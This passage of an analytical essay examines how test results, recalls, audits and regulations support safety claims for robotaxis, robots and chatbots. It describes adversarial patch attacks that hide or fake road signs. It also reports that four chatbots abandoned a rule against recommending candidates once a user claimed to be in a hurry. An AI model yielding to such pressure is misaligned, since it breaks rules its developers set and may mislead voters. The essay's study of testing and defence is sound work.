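Crash reports would have revealed little of this. A standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). Companies don't have the same duty to report an illegal pass without a collision, and NHTSA had to ask Waymo separately for video of such incidents. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that self-driving vehicles in Austin have also blocked traffic and ignored police officers, which can be dangerous even without a crash.

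Waymo's software changes as its fleet accumulates miles. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the November update. Most of the company's first 100 million miles came earlier, so a safe record over that distance would be weak evidence about a fault that the August release introduced.

A company can also make failures disappear by avoiding the conditions that cause them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), the interim remedy was tighter weather limits and updated maps, and a permanent remedy is still in development. The interim remedy was a sensible way to protect passengers, but if the cars then have no trouble with floods, that shows only that they are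 avoiding them. The same is true of construction zones while the cars are off the freeways.

Comparing the record before and after a fix is also unreliable, because the season, the size of the fleet and the cities it serves change too. Waymo's gradual installation offered a better comparison, since cars with and without the fix drove the same streets between 5 and 17 November. If Waymo published how many buses each group encountered and how many it passed illegally, outsiders could separate the effect of the fix from most of these other changes, especially if the order of installation was random. Austin alone would provide too few cases, since its usual rate implies only two or three illegal passes in 12 days, but Waymo could combine data from all its cities.

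### Whether anyone has attacked a deployed system

None of the recall reports described above lists an attack as a cause. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone outside research using an optimised patch to make a car or robot fail in ordinary use.

Such attacks may still have happened without becoming public. If each one had a 1% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 5% chance that none of 300 attacks had. A patch that made a car miss a sign might cause no crash, and the attacker could remove it before anyone looked. Even with video, an investigator might mistake a pattern of stickers for graffiti and blame the software.

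If a patch stayed on a busy street and worked reliably, cars would repeatedly fail at the same place, and a company that monitors its fleet should notice, as Waymo noticed the clusters at roadworks. The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against lasting, effective patches on robotaxi routes than against a brief attack on one vehicle. The evidence is weaker still for privately owned cars if nobody compares their failures at the same sign.

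We might also expect few attacks because most of the patches that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars never worked, and a vandal can more simply cover a sign with a bag. But attacks could become more common if they became easier or more reliable, and the lack of recorded attacks before then would do little to help predict the change.

Ordinary objects can cause the same errors without an attacker. The six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise real closure signs and drove past them, which is the intended result of a hiding attack. A billboard with a life-size picture of a stop sign could have the same effect as an appearing attack. A driving system has to handle both the billboard and a malicious poster.

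The frequency of accidental errors can't be used to estimate the risk from attacks, because attackers can choose where to cause an error. A billboard that triggers a false stop was placed to advertise, but an attacker can look for the junction where a false stop would do the most harm.

### Robots controlled by learned policies

Robot arms and other robots controlled by learned policies appear to have no comparable public record. Waymo's failures became public partly because US law requires vehicle manufacturers to report safety defects, and partly because they happened on public streets, in front of witnesses and cameras. A warehouse robot usually works out of public view, so if it drops a box or nearly hits someone, the only record may be the company's own.

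To fill this gap, readers would need to know how many tasks a company's robots attempted, which software version they ran, and how often a person stepped in, along with the number of accidents. Suppose a robot completes 990 of 1,000 tasks, but a worker steps in to rescue it during 150 of those 990. The company could publish a success rate of 99%, even though the robot completed only 840 tasks, or 84%, on its own.

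Records of near misses and unexpected contact would also matter, for the same reason that illegal passes matter for school buses. Investigating a possible attack would require the camera images from before the failure, because a log of the arm's movements would not show what was in front of the robot.

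## What test results can support in a safety claim

Failures in use can be recorded only after a system is released, so developers have to use tests to argue that it is safe enough to release. The simplest argument is that the system passed a test and is therefore acceptably safe in use. That conclusion needs at least six more premises, and each was false in at least one of the cases described so far.

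1. The tested configuration is the one in use. A Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, and a test of the driving software alone would have left the assistant out.
2. The test conditions cover the conditions of use. Reflective patches that do almost nothing by day fooled two commercial cars at night.
3. The measured outcome tracks harm. One patch hid a stop sign in 71.2% of frames, but the simulated car still stopped.
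4. The testers' attacks are as good as a real attacker's. The same simulated car ran stop signs after researchers redesigned the patches around its braking distance.
5. There are enough trials. A patch that fails to fool a car three times in a row could still work more than half the time.
6. Later updates don't void the result. A software release in August 2025 introduced the school-bus fault into a Waymo fleet that had already driven tens of millions of miles.

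If an assessor is 90% sure of each premise, and her doubts are unrelated, she can be only about 53% sure that all six hold. If any premise is false, the test result no longer shows that the system is safe, although it may still be. "Acceptably" also involves a judgement about how much risk people should bear, which testing can't settle.

A developer can drop some of the premises by claiming less. The commercial-car study supports the claim that car C3 displayed the speed limit in all 18 daylight runs at 5 mph past signs carrying six particular patches. That claim needs little more than accurate notes. Extending it to night driving would also require evidence about lighting, and extending it past C3's next software update would require evidence about the update.

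Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly ask researchers to evaluate a simulation against the claim it is meant to support. They don't assume that an experiment with more physical parts gives stronger evidence. For instance, results from a model car on a real track don't automatically carry over to a full-size car, even though the test is fully physical.

### Failures found and failures not found

One reproducible failure proves that a real product has a fault. Two patches hid a stop sign from car C2 in every run, and the 28 combinations of car, sign and attack that never worked don't weaken that result. But tests can't prove that no patch can hide the sign, because no team can try every printable pattern.

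The tester still has to rule out luck. Suppose a robot fails 20% of its tasks without any attack, and a team tries 100 patches that have no effect, three times each. The chance that the robot fails all three trials with a given patch is 0.8%, but the chance that it does so with at least one of the 100 is about 55%. The team should therefore retest its best patch in fresh trials, with a harmless object for comparison. Even a confirmed fault doesn't show how often the failure will occur in use or how much harm it will do.

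A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when the search was better. Say an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that some printable patch would defeat her product, and a team searches for one and finds nothing. She should lower her estimate to 44% if the team had only a 20% chance of finding such a patch if it existed, and to 9% if the team had a 90% chance.

The team is likely to find a working patch only if it adapts its attack to the whole system. For a car, the team would need to know how the tracker adds and deletes objects, how hard the car brakes and whether it stores the signs it has detected. It would then need to optimise the patch against all of these together. For a robot, the team would need a patch that works in every camera view and keeps working as the arm corrects its course.

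Nobody can directly measure a team's chance of finding an unknown weakness, but two checks help. If an attack fails, the team can show that it works on the same product with the tracker or defence switched off, which rules out a bad print as the cause. The developer can also plant a known weakness in a test copy and see whether the team finds it. A team that misses the planted weakness has probably missed others.

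A report of a failed attack should describe what the team knew about the system, how many patterns it tried and how long it spent. The claim that a system is "resistant to adversarial attack" is too vague for a buyer to evaluate. A buyer could evaluate a claim that five engineers with the full source code searched for three months and found no patch under 30 centimetres wide that kept the system from detecting a stop sign.

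### Whether worst-case tests exaggerate the danger

A carmaker could object that such tests overstate everyday risk, because hardly any driver will ever encounter a patch that experts spent months optimising with access to the car's source code.

An attack that usually succeeds can still cause fewer failures than an ordinary fault if cars rarely encounter it. Suppose cars of one model approach stop signs 100 million times a year and miss one ordinary sign in a million, for a total of 100 misses. A patch hides the sign 80% of the time, but the cars encounter it only ten times that year, so it adds eight misses. A headline about an "80% failure rate" would badly mislead the model's owners, and if the company could make only one repair, fixing the ordinary fault would prevent more misses.

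But the number of encounters depends on what people decide to do. If someone sticks the same patch on a sign that 1,000 of these cars pass each day, there will be about 800 misses a day at one junction, even though the car hasn't changed. Nobody could have predicted those misses from last year's failure rate.

Testing under ordinary conditions estimates how often the system fails now, while a worst-case test shows what someone could make it do. An insurer setting next year's premiums mainly needs the first. An engineer deciding whether a car should depend on a single camera needs both, because she can't easily change the design after somebody publishes a working adversarial patch. It is misleading to present the attack success rate from a worst-case test as a forecast of crashes.

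### How many trials without a failure are enough

The exact limit used earlier for the commercial cars has a simple approximation. That limit comes from setting $(1-p)^n$, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials at a failure rate of $p$, to 5%. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Robotics researchers often judge a policy on only 20 to 40 real trials, according to Badithela and colleagues. A robot that succeeds in all 20 trials could still have a failure rate as high as 13.9%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot doing 500 tasks a day in a warehouse would fail about 70 of them.

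To show that the robot fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, the developer would need about 3,000 rollouts without a failure. If one rollout fails, the developer needs about 4,700 in total. Correcting simulated trials with paired real ones reduced the number of real trials Badithela and colleagues needed by roughly a quarter at best, and did not reduce it at all when the gap between simulation and reality was too large.

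Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. A fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no worse than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time, Google's test fleet of 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles.

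That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet would need to record about 96 deaths to estimate its death rate to within 20%. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without one would be enough to match the human rate for reported injuries.

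The 2016 report concluded that developers could not show a low death rate by test-driving before release. A commercial fleet could now cover 275 million miles in under three years at Waymo's October 2025 pace of about two million miles a week. But fleets gather most of that evidence after release, with passengers on board and other people on the street.

The software also changes as the fleet drives. If a company with such a fleet made a major change every eight weeks, each version would cover about 16 million miles. If nobody died in those miles, the company could conclude only that the version's death rate is below about 19 per 100 million miles, 17 times the human rate in the report. Combining versions gives a much lower limit, but only if the company can argue that the updates didn't make the cars more dangerous.

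The 3/n rule also applies only to situations like those in the sample. Driving a hundred million miles past unaltered signs doesn't establish a limit on how often the car would miss a patched one. Testing 3,000 randomly chosen patches doesn't establish a limit on an attacker's success rate either, because an attacker doesn't choose patches at random.

### How current rules combine tests, audits and monitoring

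Regulators ask for several kinds of test because no single kind can support the whole argument. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation 185 is meant for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Other countries, including the United States, can write a parallel global technical regulation into their own laws.

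Regulation 185 is not yet in force. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object within the six months allowed by a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The global technical regulation doesn't change US law automatically. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, concludes that the United States almost certainly won't adopt the text, but that it may still influence the country.

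The rules require a manufacturer to run a safety management system and submit a safety case. Outside auditors inspect the management system. The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The evidence must include simulation, track tests and road trials. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles, report serious events to the authorities and use what it learns to update the safety case. The vehicles must also record data that investigators can use.

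Each kind of evidence supports a different part of a safety claim. If the claim is that a robotaxi stops at stop signs with stickers on them, simulation can cover thousands of sticker positions and speeds, and a track test can check some of those results with real stickers and the car's own camera. Road trials add weather, traffic and faded signs, but will rarely include the stickers. An audit can check that the company tests the software it ships and repeats the tests after an update. Monitoring can catch failures that all of these missed, but only after they happen on public roads.

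The manufacturer must also show that its simulation is credible. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists the same requirement for track and road tests. Sidley explains that the authorities must be able to understand a simulator's limitations as well as its results, and may ask for demonstrations or further tests.

ISO/PAS 34506 is the first international standard for judging whether simulations used to test automated vehicles can be trusted, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (November 2026). It covers a simulator's performance, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. The standard can support an application under Regulation 185 but doesn't replace the regulation's own requirements.

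How testers use the simulator matters especially for attacks. A simulator that predicts stopping distances to within a metre may still paste a patch onto a sign too crudely for the result to mean anything. The pasting shortcut that Yuan and Zhang tested was badly wrong at close range and steep angles. An assessor should ask whether the developer has compared simulated patches with real ones, and not accept a general certificate of realism. Regulators are still working on related problems. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins as unsettled in a separate UN discussion about replacing physical tests with virtual ones.

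Regulation 185 also requires the tests to cover the conditions in which the car will operate. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph under which assessors verify that "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" (virtual, track and real-world tests) is sufficient. Manufacturers must explain how they measure coverage and what target they set. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, overstates the requirement by writing that miles driven are not evidence. None of the paragraphs it quotes excludes mileage, although mileage would show little about coverage without a record of what the car encountered.

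The rules set no numerical limit on crashes or missed signs. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN forum that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This makes sense because developers can train a system to pass a fixed test, and several driving models did much worse when a familiar simulated route contained something new. But it also leaves much to the assessor's judgment, so two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

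Deliberate attacks could also be missed under both the new rules for automated driving and the separate rules on cybersecurity. The paragraphs that Foretellix quotes refer to foreseeable conditions and events but don't mention attacks. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* says the new rules are consistent with separate UN regulations on cybersecurity and software updates. A manufacturer might leave stickers on signs out of its cybersecurity work because they don't involve breaking into the car's software, and out of its driving tests because they aren't ordinary road conditions. An assessor can close this gap by asking which team is responsible for altered signs.

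The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, include criteria for judging the results of virtual tests and a duty to report data from vehicles in use. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that this approach never resolves the uncertainty before approval, and that it turns public roads into an extension of the laboratory and makes the public subjects of an experiment.

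Judging by the mileage arithmetic, some of this is unavoidable, because nobody can measure a very low death rate before release. Kalra and Paddock recommended rules that change as evidence comes in. But Eriksson's criticism is a good reason to begin with few vehicles in limited conditions, and to decide in advance which failures would stop the expansion. Monitoring also works only if companies report what they find. If they don't have to report near misses, outsiders may miss warnings of later crashes. The US Department of Transportation is seeking to renew its incident reporting for automated vehicles with reduced requirements, which it describes as a sharper focus on safety-critical information.

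UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in the United States in 2020, requires developers to build a safety case that links their claims to evidence, and to keep checking those claims against measurements from vehicles in use. It sets no required mileage or pass mark. A single illegal pass of a school bus is useful evidence even if nobody is hurt, because it contradicts a claim in the safety case and gives the company a reason to investigate.

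Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be resilient against attempts to exploit their weaknesses. The threats that developers must address, where appropriate, include inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not set a maximum acceptable attack success rate, and the Act leaves cars mostly to the EU's vehicle rules.

ISO 10218, a safety standard for industrial robots revised in 2025, relies on protective functions such as emergency stops and monitored limits on speed and force. It doesn't provide a method for testing how a learned policy responds to an adversarial patch, but a properly designed force limit works no matter what the policy commands. A developer can then argue that an arm won't hit anyone too hard without showing that the policy withstands every patch. But the limit wouldn't stop the arm from gently tipping a pan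 of hot oil off a table, so the developer would need other evidence or safeguards for harms like that.

### An audit of chatbots

The same premises matter for AI systems that have no camera or body. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong before the midterm elections. The story drew on an audit of seven chatbots that the consulting firm Dewey Square Group conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good.

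Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), reports that in October, 13.9% of chatbot answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About one in three answers from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, was wrong or outdated.

Anthropic questioned whether the auditors had tested the product that voters use. The auditors had done part of the work through a developer interface, which lets programs send questions directly to the model, and a spokesperson said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers through both the developer interface and the website and found them comparable.

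Anthropic's objection was reasonable, and a direct comparison is the right way to answer it. If the comparison was sound, either the safeguards were active in both versions or they did little to prevent these errors. But "comparable" could mean many things, and the comparison was internal. With 50 questions on each interface and an error rate of one in three, chance alone could produce a difference of about 18 percentage points. A comparison that small could easily miss a safeguard that prevented a third of the errors. The nonprofit could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the paired answers, and Anthropic could help by listing which safeguards the developer interface leaves out.

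Anthropic had also run its own tests, described in its *Election safeguards update*. It sent more than 600 prompts about the midterms to two Claude models, which searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. Anthropic took this to show that users consistently reach up-to-date information. But a chatbot can search the web and still give the wrong deadline if it finds an old page or misreads a new one. Both results can be correct, because Anthropic measured whether the models searched and the auditors measured whether the answers were right.

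Some of the findings may also be out of date. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve responses to people asking for voting advice. Tests run through the developer interface would not normally include those instructions, and website tests run before the change wouldn't show its effect.

NPR's own test of five chatbots led to a dispute over whether to judge a rule by how often it fails or by whether it can fail at all. All five at first declined to recommend candidates, but four produced lists of candidates to consider after NPR told them the user was in a hurry. OpenAI objected that the test deliberately sought a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said that if there is a rule against recommending candidates, "it has to work every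 time".

OpenAI is addressing how often voters see such lists, not Ahmed's concern about whether the rule holds when a user presses the chatbot to break it. NPR's test shows that the rule can fail, but not how often. Anthropic said that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September. That is one in 10,000, which could still be many people on a popular service. The figure also excludes people who asked only when or where to vote, the questions used in the audit.
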